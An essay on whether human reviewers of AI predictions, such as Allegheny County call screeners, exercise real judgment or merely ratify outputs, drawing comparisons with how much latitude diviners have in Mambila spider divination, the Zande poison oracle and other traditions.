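# Do human reviewers of AI predictions exercise judgment or only ratify them?

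## What is a human reviewer of a model's predictions supposed to add?

Human review of AI predictions, also known as human-in-the-loop oversight, includes a *review step* in which a person must approve, change or reject what a model predicts or recommends before anyone acts on it. Welfare agencies, courts, hospitals and immigration authorities all use versions of it. The usual argument for this step is that a person can catch the model's mistakes. Critics doubt that reviewers catch many, and suspect that their approval mostly makes the output acceptable. Some scholars have compared predictive models with divination, in which a diviner, like a reviewer, stands between an opaque source of answers and the people who act on them.

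Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has run a review step of this kind since 2016, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how it works. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener, the caseworker who helps decide which reports the county investigates, checks the details with the caller and against official records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that draws on the county's administrative data, then produces a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. If it is 18 or above and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If it is 12 or below and every child is at least 7, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects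 closing the report. Otherwise the screener sees the number and no default. Supervisors may override either default. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

### Correcting errors and making decisions acceptable

Policymakers who require a human reviewer rarely say what the reviewer is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles, including slowing a process down, preserving jobs and providing someone to hold legally liable. The two that matter most here are correcting the system's errors and justifying its decisions to the people they affect.

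Reviewers can correct more than plain mistakes. A model that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. Crootof and colleagues also describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and garnish their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. If the two groups of cases were alike, review greatly reduced the error rate but left it unacceptably high.

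*Legitimation* means making a decision acceptable to those it affects, whether or not it is correct. People who lose a job or a parole hearing want reasons, and a person can give them satisfying ones when many models cannot. According to Crootof and colleagues, the person's presence may make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons are inaccurate. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate as the AI's role in it grew, although where the data came from mattered far more than who or what decided.

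The same review step can let officials correct a system's recommendations and help a department defend the system. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next immigration action for officials to consider. It applies written rules and, the department maintains, is not a trained model, but an official still accepts or rejects each recommendation, as a reviewer of a model's predictions might. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a freedom-of-information request, records the department's account that staff may reject any recommendation they find inappropriate and have no targets for acceptance. The department also relied on this arrangement when it told the Commissioner that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

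The Commissioner accepted that description. But the dispute was about which documents the department could withhold, so the ruling is poor evidence of how carefully officials read. *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis of the disclosed papers by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. That gives a hurried official a reason to accept, though the group had no figures on how many do.

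### Ratification, ceremony and the four outcomes

*Ratification* is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the output was. A single approved decision can't show whether the reviewer would also have approved a different output, because a careful reader and a person who clicked without reading leave the same record. To tell them apart, someone has to change the output and see whether the reviewer still approves.

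Allegheny County did this by accident when a software fault gave screeners some wrong scores in the tool's first year. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they saw and the scores the tool should have shown. The decisions fitted the correct scores better, whereas screeners who only ratified would have followed the scores they saw. The finding describes a pattern across many referrals, so some screeners may still have followed a wrong score.

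*Ceremonial oversight* occurs when the review step as a whole makes decisions look legitimate but does not change them in response to errors. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, contrasts ceremonial review with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It also reports a repeated warning in the literature that review becomes mere sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough.

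Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't in practice judge independently, for lack of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. Their phrase describes the reviewer's capacity, whereas ceremonial oversight concerns what the review step actually does. Oversight can be ceremonial even when the reviewer is capable of independent judgment, since a reviewer with an hour for each case and full authority may still approve everything.

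*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer misses what the system missed. A screener makes an error of commission by opening an investigation because of the high-risk label when nothing in the caller's account supports one. A screener makes an error of omission by overlooking a danger the caller described because the tool raised no alarm.

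An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the model's output. It is correct when it removes an error and harmful when it creates one. A review can therefore end in four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's output is right** | The right decision stands | Harmful override: a new error |
| **Model's output is wrong** | The error passes through | Correct override: an error removed |

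Human review raises accuracy only when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. Accuracy may not be the only thing that matters, because errors differ in the harm they cause. In child welfare, a needless investigation intrudes on a family, while a missed danger can leave a child injured.

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the reviewer's final decision matches the model's output. Organisations can compute it from their own logs without knowing which decisions were right, and that is also its weakness. For a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Then:

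- agreement rate = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)
- final accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A perfect reviewer corrects every error and overrides nothing else, so *c* is 1, *h* is 0, and the agreement rate equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who approves everything leaves 100 errors. A careful reviewer overturns 80 outputs, correcting 60 errors and introducing 20, which leaves 60 errors. Another reviewer overturns 80 outputs at random, which on average corrects 8 errors and introduces 72, leaving 164. The careful reviewer and the random one both agree with the model in 920 cases.

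A high agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are exercising judgment. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly note that when reviewers approve outputs unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or ceremonial review. A low agreement rate alone doesn't settle the question either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) includes rejection and correction rates among the things to verify, but warns that a high correction rate need not mean desirable oversight and also calls for qualitative review of cases.

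The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with the tool on 61% of the referrals it marked for automatic investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. In a 2018 study, Chouldechova and colleagues found that supervisors had overridden about a quarter of such referrals. Both figures show that staff did not approve everything, but not whether their overrides were correct.

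Finding that out requires knowing which decisions were right, and in child welfare that is uncertain. The tool predicts whether a judge will remove the child from home, which is another official's decision and only a proxy for danger to the child. When the county closes a report without investigating, it may never learn what an investigation would have found.

### Ritual and the comparison with divination

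A *ritual* here is a prescribed act that takes effect because someone performs it, regardless of what that person finds out. For example, a registrar's pronouncement makes a couple married whatever the registrar has noticed about them. Every review step is partly a ritual, because the approval takes effect whether or not the reviewer has read the file, and ceremonial oversight consists only of that ritual.

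*Divination* (Espírito Santo, 2019) describes divination as both a ritual and a way to answer a personal or social quandary. Among the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s, a diviner gave poison to a fowl, and the bird's death or survival answered a question. A test on a second fowl had to confirm the verdict. The result had the force of law, and a man could not avenge a killing until the oracle had authorised it. The Mambila of Cameroon use the results of spider divination as evidence in court. In many traditions, the diviner has some latitude in interpreting the result.

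Lazaro (2023), in *Algorithmic Divination*, compares predictive algorithms with the divination practices that Cicero debated in a treatise of 44 BC. In the treatise, Cicero's brother Quintus defends divination and wants it judged by its results, not its causes. Advocates of big data similarly argue that a prediction only has to work. Lazaro holds that, besides making predictions, both practices provide legitimate grounds for decisions. If a diviner's verdict proved wrong, people blamed the interpreter, which protected the god's honour. Crootof and colleagues discuss a modern counterpart, the "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology.

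*On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay by Carlson, Wilenius and Corliss on CASTAC's anthropology blog, describes responsibility moving the other way, from people to the procedure. When a hunter follows the burn marks on a caribou shoulder blade, neither the hunter nor the diviner who read them has made a purely personal choice of hunting ground, so the answer appears to have no author. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls this "ostensive detachment", and the essay argues that algorithms suit this purpose well because people already regard numbers as impartial. Both accounts can be true of one review step, since after a bad decision the official can blame the score and the agency can blame the official who approved it.

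The comparison with oracles has one large limit, because researchers can measure a model's accuracy and often find it high, whereas the oracles in these studies have no known predictive power. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), as reported by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, tested a similar model in California against the manual assessment already in use there. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked as highest risk, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the manual assessment ranked highest. Espírito Santo recounts that when the Zande poison oracle failed or gave contradictory answers, people blamed a broken taboo, angry ghosts or the wrong variety of poison.

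The CASTAC essay passes over this difference too quickly. It treats accuracy as beside the point in divination, and claims that the accuracy of models of Covid severity also mattered much less than the pursuit of consensus and hope. That is hard to accept for a score that can prompt an investigation of a family. *The Age of Digital Divination*, written for SAPIENS by the anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas, is more careful. It notes that a state's algorithm can do harm on a scale that an oracle consulted by one family cannot, and that much AI, like divination, has no causal model of the world. But a correlation can predict well even when nobody knows its cause, whereas the snail trails that some diviners read have not been shown to predict anything.

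The comparison is therefore about the people around the source: who may interpret a result, who may set it aside and who answers for it. In a comment on the CASTAC essay, the anthropologist David Zeitlyn suggests also asking what clients do with the advice. Accuracy still matters when applying findings about diviners to reviewers. A diviner who adjusts a verdict to something the family can accept loses no predictive accuracy, because the oracle had none, but a reviewer who does the same with a good model's output will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

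## How much do diviners decide for themselves?

Some diviners can shape a verdict freely, while others must follow rules that their neighbours also know. *Interpretive latitude* is the range of readings that a diviner or reviewer may give to the same result. It is easiest to compare in *mechanical divination*, in which the diviner reads the outcome of a physical procedure, such as how a spider has moved some leaves. Zeitlyn points out in *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* that a diviner can make a procedural mistake only in mechanical divination. When a possessed medium speaks, the possession guarantees the answer, and onlookers have no procedure to check.

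### Two ways of reading a spider

Peoples across southern Cameroon divine with large spiders that live in burrows. Zeitlyn's *Spiders in and out of Court* compares two of these peoples, the Mambila and, further south, the Banen. He did fieldwork among the Mambila, and for the Banen he relied on Idelette Dugast, an ethnographer who worked there from the mid-1930s to the late 1950s. In both places the diviner arranges marked leaf-cards and other objects near the mouth of a burrow, covers them, and waits for the spider to come out and disturb them, leaving a pattern that serves as the answer.

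A Mambila diviner, who is always a man, sets an old pot with its base knocked out over the burrow. He places a stick and a stone inside the pot, on opposite sides of the hole. He stacks the leaf-cards about 10 cm away and lays two of them across the hole. He asks a question with two possible answers, one for the stick and one for the stone. The stone's answer may be the opposite of the stick's, a rival explanation, or an instruction to "divine further", which always implies that something evil is involved. He covers the pot and leaves for ten to fifteen minutes. The animal inside is usually a land crab rather than a spider, but Mambila use the same word for both and treat them alike.

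The diviner reads the result by rules that Mambila men readily explained to Zeitlyn by drawing on the ground:

| What the diviner finds | How he reads it |
|---|---|
| A card on or near the stick | The stick's answer |
| A card on or near the stone | The stone's answer |
| A card on the stick but pointing at the stone, or the reverse | The answer it points at |
| One card on the stick and one on the stone | Usually no answer |
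| A card pushed into the stack | The meaning of the card just above it becomes part of the answer |
| A card pulled down into the hole | A warning, often of death |

A diviner reads the positions of the leaf-cards and consults a card's meaning only when the card has entered the stack. A set may have as many as 76 cards, each with its own symbol and meaning, which could give him plenty of material for a story. Interviewed by Feuchtwang in *David Zeitlyn on his book, Mambila Divination*, Zeitlyn called this limited use of the meanings a puzzle, since the same diviners will talk about the symbols at length.

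The rules still leave diviners some choice. One diviner ignored where a card pointed and looked at whether it had turned over, which another diviner ignored. Diviners also read some answers more closely than others. A card on the stone that points out of the pot can mean the trouble comes from outside the family's compound, but diviners often skip this detail when the client already has the answer he prefers. Even so, Zeitlyn found far more agreement among Mambila diviners than another ethnographer had reported among the nearby Bamiléké.

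Most adult Mambila men know at least the basic rules, so a diviner's neighbours can question his reading. The rules made readings more consistent but did not ensure that they were correct. The chief's court accepted divination results as authoritative evidence, and they could be the main evidence against a person accused of witchcraft. In such cases, two respected diviners with no personal involvement had to do the divining. The chief could then refer the accused to the national courts, where witchcraft was an imprisonable offence and the diviners testified for the prosecution. Sentences ran from six months to ten years. Several people from Somié, the village where Zeitlyn worked, spent over a year in custody before a court acquitted them.

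A Banen diviner asks one question in the evening and reads the answer the next morning. At that pace he can't narrow a problem down by elimination, so he asks about everything at once. In an example from Dugast, the diviner asks whether the client will outlive the year, whether he has a bad fate, whether his enemies want to kill him and whether he will defeat them this month.

The equipment is also more elaborate. Four notched batons lie over the hole, a good pair and a bad pair, each with a male and a female. Eight stones around the hole can stand for particular people. The batons' new positions give the outline of the answer, and a set of 84 cards supplies details such as the ingredients of a medicine. For example, when the good male baton lies in one position, the diviner says it is "at the crossroads". The client must then avoid crossroads that day, because the diviner "has seen a corpse".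 If the baton stands for an opponent, this means the opponent will die and the client has nothing to fear.

Banen consult the spider about illness, journeys, marriages and where to build a house. The result may start a witchcraft accusation, but it doesn't count as evidence in court. An accused person would instead swear an oath while holding a tortoise, which people believed would kill a liar, or undergo an ordeal. Zeitlyn summarises the differences as follows:

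| | Banen | Mambila |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs | Yes | No |
| Lineages | Yes | No |
| Spider's results used in court | No | Yes |
| Overnight divination | Yes | No |
| Constraint on interpretation | Low | High |

The first row is a simplification. The Mambila in Cameroon have a chief's court only because they borrowed the institution of a chief from their neighbours, the Tikar.

According to Zeitlyn, a general question produces a vague answer, which the diviner must interpret heavily to make definite. Anyone who dislikes the result can then accuse him of bias or manipulation, so such a reading is a poor basis for a chief's ruling. A Mambila reading invites less suspicion because the diviner appears to add little. The Mambila also have no lineages, so their elders have more need of an outside source to back them than Banen elders do, who already have authority through seniority in a lineage.

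Public scrutiny may also affect how diviners read. Zeitlyn finds it plausible that each Banen diviner is free to develop his own style because nobody argues over the results in court. He is more doubtful that use in court keeps Mambila readings strict. Such an influence is possible, since the senior men who divine also discuss and decide court cases, but he is unsure what sort of data could confirm it.

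Because the two peoples differ on every row of the table, comparing them can't show which difference matters. The evidence that Banen diviners had freedom to interpret is also weaker than the table suggests, because Dugast published only a few readings of the batons. The diviners may have had unrecorded standard readings for many other patterns.

### Poison, verses, baskets and lots

The Zande poison oracle belongs near the Mambila end of the scale. The operator gave poison to a fowl, which either lived or died, and Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book on the Azande discussed at length how little the operator could manipulate the result. Photographs in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* show one person giving the poison and another putting the question. A dissatisfied party could take the case to a higher court and finally to the king, whose oracle worked the same way. Zeitlyn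 thinks it is no coincidence that such a politically important oracle left so little to interpretation.

However, Azande consulted the poison oracle away from their homes to keep the session secret, so an audience can't be what kept the readings strict. Their witchfinders, by contrast, performed in public and had great latitude. Drawing on Evans-Pritchard, Werbner (1973) describes in *The Superabundance of Understanding* how a witchfinder danced and then spoke in disconnected words and innuendo, which the client and the audience had to fill in. If anyone objected, the witchfinder or the client could deny having accused anybody. Scrutiny can therefore make an interpreter vaguer as well as stricter. The poison oracle and the Mambila spider both gave answers that a court would act on, so the answers had to be definite.

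In Ifá, the divination of the Yoruba of Nigeria, the client does much of the interpreting. In *Ifa Divination* (1969), the anthropologist William Bascom describes how the diviner manipulates palm nuts or casts a chain to obtain one of 256 figures, then recites verses that belong to it. The diviner can't choose the figure. The client, who need not have told the diviner what the problem is, recognises which of the recited verses applies. How this works in practice is less certain. In 1990, Zeitlyn complained that scholars had documented Ifá's verses and mathematics thoroughly but had barely studied what happens in a consultation.

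The basket diviners of the Ndembu in northern Zambia had much more latitude. A diviner shook a basket of small objects and interpreted how they landed. One object, a figure of a man huddled with his chin on his hands, represented an indecisive person. The anthropologist Victor Turner, who collected his essays on the subject in *Revelation and Divination in Ndembu Ritual* (1975), saw the diviner as something between a judge and a ritual expert, who exposed hidden quarrels so that the group could deal with them. The diviner did this partly by intuiting how clients were responding to him.

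De Boeck and Devisch (1994), in *Ndembu, Luunda and Yaka Divination Compared*, think that Turner treated the diviner too much as a reader who uncovers an existing social order. They argue that the session itself creates new relations between people. They also object that Turner relied mostly on what a few specialists told him the objects meant and gave less attention to how diviners used them. Both accounts give the diviner a large part in the result, but neither measures how much two diviners would differ if given the same basket.

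Kalanga diviners in Botswana have almost no freedom in naming a result but a great deal in applying it, so they don't fit at a single point between the Mambila and the Banen. The client throws four two-sided pieces of ivory or wood, known as the Old Male, Young Male, Old Female and Young Female. The pieces can land in 16 ways, each with a standard name, such as Endurance or Fatigue. Many adults know the names, although diviners disagree about a few. The diviner then recites stock verses about each throw. He can shorten a verse, bring in a line from a throw that didn't come up, or spend longer on one throw than on another.

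### Making sense of random answers

A diviner who interprets freely may be exercising judgment, or may only be fitting a story to random results. An experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, first published in 1962, shows how readily people do this. As Zeitlyn recounts it, American university students described a personal problem to an adviser over an intercom, asked yes-or-no questions, and recorded their thoughts about each answer. The adviser was an experimenter reading yeses and noes from a list, in a random order that was set in advance and was the same for every student.

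One student, who was Jewish, asked whether he should keep dating a girl who was not, since his family disapproved. The adviser said no, and the student reflected that his father's dislike might grow and that an outsider might see things he could not. He then asked whether he should discuss the matter with his father again, and the adviser said yes. The adviser took both answers from a list and the student supplied all the reasons, though the answers sound like the advice of a cautious friend.

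Garfinkel found that students revised the meaning of their earlier questions to suit later answers, and put up with puzzling answers, hoping later ones would explain them. When answers conflicted, they assumed that the adviser had since learned more or changed his mind, or that they had phrased the question badly. Some suspected that the answers might be random but didn't test the idea, and the suspicion faded if the answers made good sense. Students who stayed suspicious didn't want to continue.

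These students could explain answers that contained no information, so a reviewer who can explain why a model gave a score has not shown that the score is informative. The experiment doesn't show that the students decided badly, because their questions had no known right answers and Garfinkel had no comparison group with a real adviser. A random "no" may even have helped the first student by making him think about how his father would react.

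### When the answers contradict each other

Another of Garfinkel's students was studying physics and asked whether to change subjects. The adviser said no. Eight questions later the student asked whether he would get a degree, and the adviser again said no. The student was so surprised that he asked whether the adviser was still there.

Zeitlyn explains why this answer caused trouble when others had not. If the student wasn't going to get a physics degree, he ought to change subjects. The advice to stay therefore implied that he would get one, and the later answer denied it. Some part of this reasoning must be rejected, but logic alone doesn't determine which. In conversation, people can resolve such a problem by treating an unsuitable reply as a rejection of the question. If someone suggests going to the pub and a friend asks whether they have looked in their diary, the friend hasn't answered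 yes or no, and the first speaker understands that there is something else to consider. Zeitlyn argues that the student interpreted the contradiction this way, and that Mambila diviners do the same.

His example is a six-hour session in January 1987. A man named Wong, whose daughter had malaria, went to an expert diviner named Bi to find out whether witchcraft was involved and whether a *sua*, a ritual oath against causing harm, would protect her. The diviners put 42 questions to two spiders. Late in the session they asked one spider whether the oath would end the problem, and while they waited they put similar questions to the other. The order in which the results came in was this:

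1. The oath was the right treatment.
2. The oath would not end the problem.
3. The witch was a woman.
4. The oath would not end the problem.
5. The oath would end it, and there was no other witchcraft to deal with.
6. The oath would end it, and nobody had buried harmful substances.

The second result contradicted the first. The diviners took this to mean that they had overlooked some witchcraft, so they asked about the witch's sex. The answer fitted a quarrel they already knew about, between Wong's wife and a female relative of his over the use of a field. An oath is the usual remedy for such quarrels because both sides swear not to use witchcraft to win. The diviners still had to rule out anything worse, such as harmful substances buried near the house. Once the last two answers had ruled this out, the diviners accepted the oath as the remedy and ignored the earlier contradictions.

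De Vos (2017), in *The Logic of Divinatory Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by putting Mambila sessions and dialogues from the student experiment into formal logic. Both settings allow only two answers, so "no" can come to mean "no, unless". In Wong's case, for example, the oath would not end the illness unless the quarrel was the only source of witchcraft. De Vos found that people in both settings often took a contradiction as a sign to ask a different question.

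Zeitlyn considers the more cynical possibility that, because the oath is the standard response to many problems, everyone knew the outcome in advance and the diviners kept asking until they got it. He rejects this because it ignores the diviners' reasoning, and because people can choose a familiar remedy with care each time. He is right that the diviners were thinking, but they could reason carefully and still only ratify the oath if every line of reasoning led back to it. Whether they exercised judgment depends on whether different answers would have produced a different remedy.

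How much diviners decide for themselves depends on when they stop asking. Suppose each answer about the oath were as random as a coin toss. If the diviners accepted the first two successive answers that agreed with each other, they would choose the oath half the time. If they accepted only two successive answers in favour of the oath, they would always choose it in the end, after six questions on average. In Wong's session, two successive answers went against the oath, and the diviners kept asking. Two then went in its favour, and the diviners accepted them.

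This looks like the rule that always ends in the oath. But the final questions also offered a specific alternative, buried witchcraft, and the diviners might well have looked for it if the cards had moved the other way. Settling the matter would take many sessions, including some in which the spider kept indicating an unwelcome answer.

### What a neighbour knows

Unlike Garfinkel's adviser, who knew nothing about the students, a local Kalanga diviner often knows his clients' affairs in detail. Werbner recorded two seances in which this knowledge shaped the reading.

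One divination was for a woman with a painful pregnancy. Her husband suspected his father's sister, who was sitting with them, of sorcery. The woman threw the lots seven times. On the sixth throw, only the Old Female landed with its marked side up, which could have identified an old woman as a sorceress. The diviner lived nearby and shared the husband's suspicion, but he interpreted the throw differently. He linked it to the previous throw, which he had already connected with spirits, and pointed out that throws that would have confirmed the suspicion had not come up. He concluded that an ancestor on the woman's mother's side was angry, and that her mother could calm the spirit with a small ritual. Afterwards he told Werbner in confidence that he still believed the husband's aunt was practising sorcery.

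His argument from missing throws is less rigorous than it sounds, because a diviner can nearly always make one. Seven throws can produce at most seven of the sixteen combinations, so at least nine are always missing. The lots therefore did little to determine his conclusion. He drew on his knowledge of the family and his view that accusing a sorcerer might achieve nothing, while calming the spirits could help. He was exercising judgment, although his clients took the conclusion as a finding of the lots and weren't told what he privately believed.

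In the other seance a man divined for his own wife, who couldn't sleep. An earlier diviner had told her to have her relatives perform a healing ritual, and she had come home saying they had done it. One of her throws paired the Old Male with the Old Female, which could have pointed to the husband himself and a debt to her family. He argued against that reading and declared that her relatives had not completed the ritual. She then admitted that most of them had refused. He insisted he had learned this from the lots, though he had recently visited a kinsman who lived near her family. His inside knowledge may well have helped him find the truth, but his freedom to interpret the throws also let him clear himself of blame.

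Clients had some protection because the names of the throws were common knowledge. After another seance, about the sudden deaths of several cattle, a dissatisfied woman showed neighbours and relatives a list of her throws and reinterpreted them. They agreed with her that the diviner had not said all he knew because he feared a lawsuit. Fear also limited what a local diviner would say. At one seance a woman from the same hamlet, whom the client suspected of sorcery, asked the diviner whether the sorcery had come from far away. He declined to answer because "we eat together", and a neighbour he named might poison his food. For serious accusations Kalanga preferred a distant diviner, who had less to fear from the people involved but knew less about them.

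### Choosing the questions

When the rules for reading the cards are strict, diviners exercise much of their judgment in choosing the questions. A Mambila diviner has little say in what a card on the stick means, but he decides what the stick stands for. No rule required Wong's diviners to ask about a woman, or about buried substances. They chose those alternatives from what they knew of the family and of witchcraft, and the spider could only pick between them.

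*Divination and Ontologies* (Zeitlyn, 2021) draws on more than 600 Mambila consultations. Most concern immediate problems, and clients usually phrase their questions to allow a tolerable answer. In July 2013, a man who wanted to build a house asked whether to do it that year or wait. The answer was to wait until the following year. He had not asked whether he would ever have a house, so the answer could not be that he wouldn't.

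A senior diviner told Zeitlyn that nobody asks whether a sick person will die, because divination doesn't lie, and if it said the person would die, death would be certain. If nobody asks, the person may still recover. Some Mambila avoid the problem by not consulting the spider at all. Zeitlyn later interviewed people about crises in their lives and found that even diviners had often been reluctant to divine, and that several people had given it up because they disliked the answers.

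Rulers have also controlled the questions. In Foumban, the capital of the Bamoun kingdom in western Cameroon, an old law made consulting the spider punishable by death. Zeitlyn explains that the Bamoun believed their spiders told the truth, so the danger was that an enemy could use one to find out whether the chief was ill.

A person who reviews a model's output usually has neither kind of freedom. In Allegheny County, the screening tool's designers decided that it would estimate the chance of a child's removal from home within two years. A call screener who doubts that this is the right question can't ask the tool whether a visit from a support worker would make the child safer. The screener can ask the caller more questions, look at the county's records and, with a supervisor, depart from the recommendation. A Mambila diviner who gets a puzzling answer can also ask the spider something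 else.

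## Why keep a reviewer who almost never changes the answer?

Wong could probably have divined for his daughter himself, since most married Mambila men know how. Zeitlyn explains that Wong went to Bi because he wanted Bi to endorse the result. Bi was one of the two elders who choose a new chief, and he was skilled enough to correct a mistaken reading. The visit gave Wong both a check on the answer and an answer that other people would respect. An organisation may keep a reviewer who rarely corrects anything because the reviewer's approval still leads other people to respect the answer.

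### How an oracle settles a quarrel

In a 1963 article on the social context of divination, George Park argued that diviners make contested decisions acceptable. *Divination: A Cognitive Perspective* (Hong, 2025) describes one of Park's examples, the choice of a site for a house. A man choosing a site may be deciding whether to stay near his relatives or leave them, so the choice affects his whole family. His relatives may take offence if he simply announces that he is leaving, but if a diviner finds the site, the move looks less like a personal decision and gives them less to quarrel about.

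In *Why divination?*, Boyer (2020) explains that people discount what someone with a stake in the answer tells them, so they trust an answer that seems to have no author, as the caribou hunters did. Boyer thinks this "ostensive detachment" matters most when an answer will hurt some people more than others, as when a village wants to know who caused a misfortune. Most people would rather agree on some version of events than keep arguing, and the diviner supplies a version that almost all of them can accept with little harm to themselves.

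A diviner's verdict can do great harm to the person it blames, while everyone else gets an agreed explanation and loses almost nothing. Hong quotes an account of the Shona of Zimbabwe in which a senior man collects a token, such as a string of beads, from every woman in his village and sends them all to a diviner. The diviner returns only the token of the woman he finds guilty of causing an illness or a death. She can demand a second diviner, but if he also finds her guilty, her husband sends her back to her family and asks for the marriage to be dissolved.

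An answer can settle a quarrel even if it is random. The economist Peter Leeson shows how in *Oracles* (2014), a game-theoretic analysis of the Zande poison oracle. In his model, two neighbours have offended each other, and each can apologise or refuse. If only one apologises, he gets 0 and the other gets a positive payoff *y*. If both apologise, each gets *y*/2. If both refuse, the quarrel grows and each gets a negative payoff *x*.

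Each neighbour would like the other to apologise, but both do worst if neither does. When they can't coordinate, the most plausible equilibrium is one in which each refuses with probability *y*/(*y* − 2*x*). If *y* is 2 and *x* is −1, each refuses half the time, both refuse in a quarter of their quarrels, and each gets 0.5 on average.

Suppose an oracle decides, with even odds, which of them should apologise. They never both refuse, and each gets *y*/2 on average, which is 1 in this example. Neither gains by disobeying if he expects the other to obey. The man told to apologise would get −1 instead of 0 by refusing, and the other would get 1 instead of 2 by apologising unnecessarily. The odds need not be even, but a neighbour who lost too often would do better without the oracle. In this example, each must win at least a quarter of the time.

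The Zande procedure produces even odds. The operator gives poison to one fowl and then to a second, with the question reversed, and the verdict counts only if one bird dies and the other lives. According to Leeson, this tends to discard verdicts from poison that is too strong or too weak. But if both birds have the same chance of dying and react independently, "dies, lives" is exactly as likely as "lives, dies" whatever the strength of the poison. With poison that kills 90% of fowls, each sequence occurs 9% of the time, and the other 82% of consultations give no verdict. The mathematician John von Neumann described the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin.

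Either verdict from the oracle then ends the quarrel. If the neighbour is found innocent, the man who suspected him becomes friendlier. If the neighbour is found guilty of witchcraft, a messenger lays the dead fowl's wing in front of him. The neighbour says he is sorry and did not know he was bewitching anyone, and he blows water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill.

Leeson limits his theory to petty grievances, in which nobody is clearly in the right and a random answer does little harm. An impartial procedure is a good way to decide who apologises first in such a dispute. But it is a bad way to find out what somebody did, and the Azande also consulted the poison oracle about adultery. By the same arithmetic, an innocent man accused of adultery would have an even chance of being found guilty.

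### Do people want only an answer they can agree on?

Zeitlyn objected in 1990 that accounts like Park's describe what divination does for a community but leave out the consultation itself, including how diviner and client reason together. They also don't account for the possibility that a mechanical diviner will make a mistake. If Wong had needed only an acceptable answer, Bi's ability to correct the reading would not have mattered. Zeitlyn concedes that such accounts may be enough for possessed mediums, and that a theory of divination's social effects could build on a close study of consultations.

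Leeson's later theory partly meets this objection, because the details of the procedure are central to it. But he explains the second fowl as a way to make the result random, whereas Azande used it to make sure the result was true.

Hong gives further evidence that people want accuracy. Greek and Chinese commanders repeated their divinations before battle, and Lisa Raphals, whom Hong quotes, points out that a commander who only wanted to raise morale would have stopped at the first favourable answer. In Uganda, a sick schoolboy rejected every cause a Gisu diviner suggested. He later admitted that he suspected witchcraft himself and that one of the names the diviner had mentioned was plausible. He had kept quiet because he wanted the diviner to tell him.

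Hong concludes that divination can serve its social purposes only if enough people believe that it gives true answers. For example, a general who invents an omen to encourage his soldiers needs soldiers who believe in omens. Leeson's model requires less, since two neighbours could settle a dispute by tossing a coin if they trusted each other to accept the result. In practice, though, a man who believes that the oracle has found him guilty has a better reason to apologise than one who has lost a coin toss.

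### How failures disappear

In 2021, Hong and Joseph Henrich published a formal model of why people who care about accuracy may not notice that a method doesn't work. In Hong's summary, people judge a method partly by whether it fits their beliefs about how the world works, and also by their own experience, other people's stories and seeing others use it. If the stories leave out failures, people can overestimate a useless method even when they learn sensibly from the evidence.

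Predicting the sex of an unborn child is a good test because guessing is right about half the time. Hong and a colleague searched Chinese historical texts, from inscriptions on oracle bones to local gazetteers, and found that about 90% of the recorded predictions were correct. If the methods did no better than chance and nobody invented a success, the writers must have been about nine times as likely to record a success as a failure.

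Suppose a woman has seen diviners make ten predictions, five of them right, and has heard about ten more, nine of them right. If she gives all twenty equal weight, she will conclude that divination works 70% of the time. When she then consults a diviner about her own pregnancy, her neighbours may take this as a sign that divination works.

Selective reporting could make a review step look better than it is. Suppose half of a department's overrides are correct, and staff are nine times as likely to tell their managers about a correct override as about a harmful one. Then 90% of the overrides the managers hear about will be correct. They could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of all overrides, if someone can establish the right answers.

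### The Roman chickens

People can also keep practising divination for its public value after they stop believing in it. Roman magistrates sought Jupiter's approval for public business by taking the auspices, or watching for signs such as the behaviour of birds. Armies carried caged chickens for this purpose, and it was an excellent omen if the birds ate so eagerly that food fell from their beaks.

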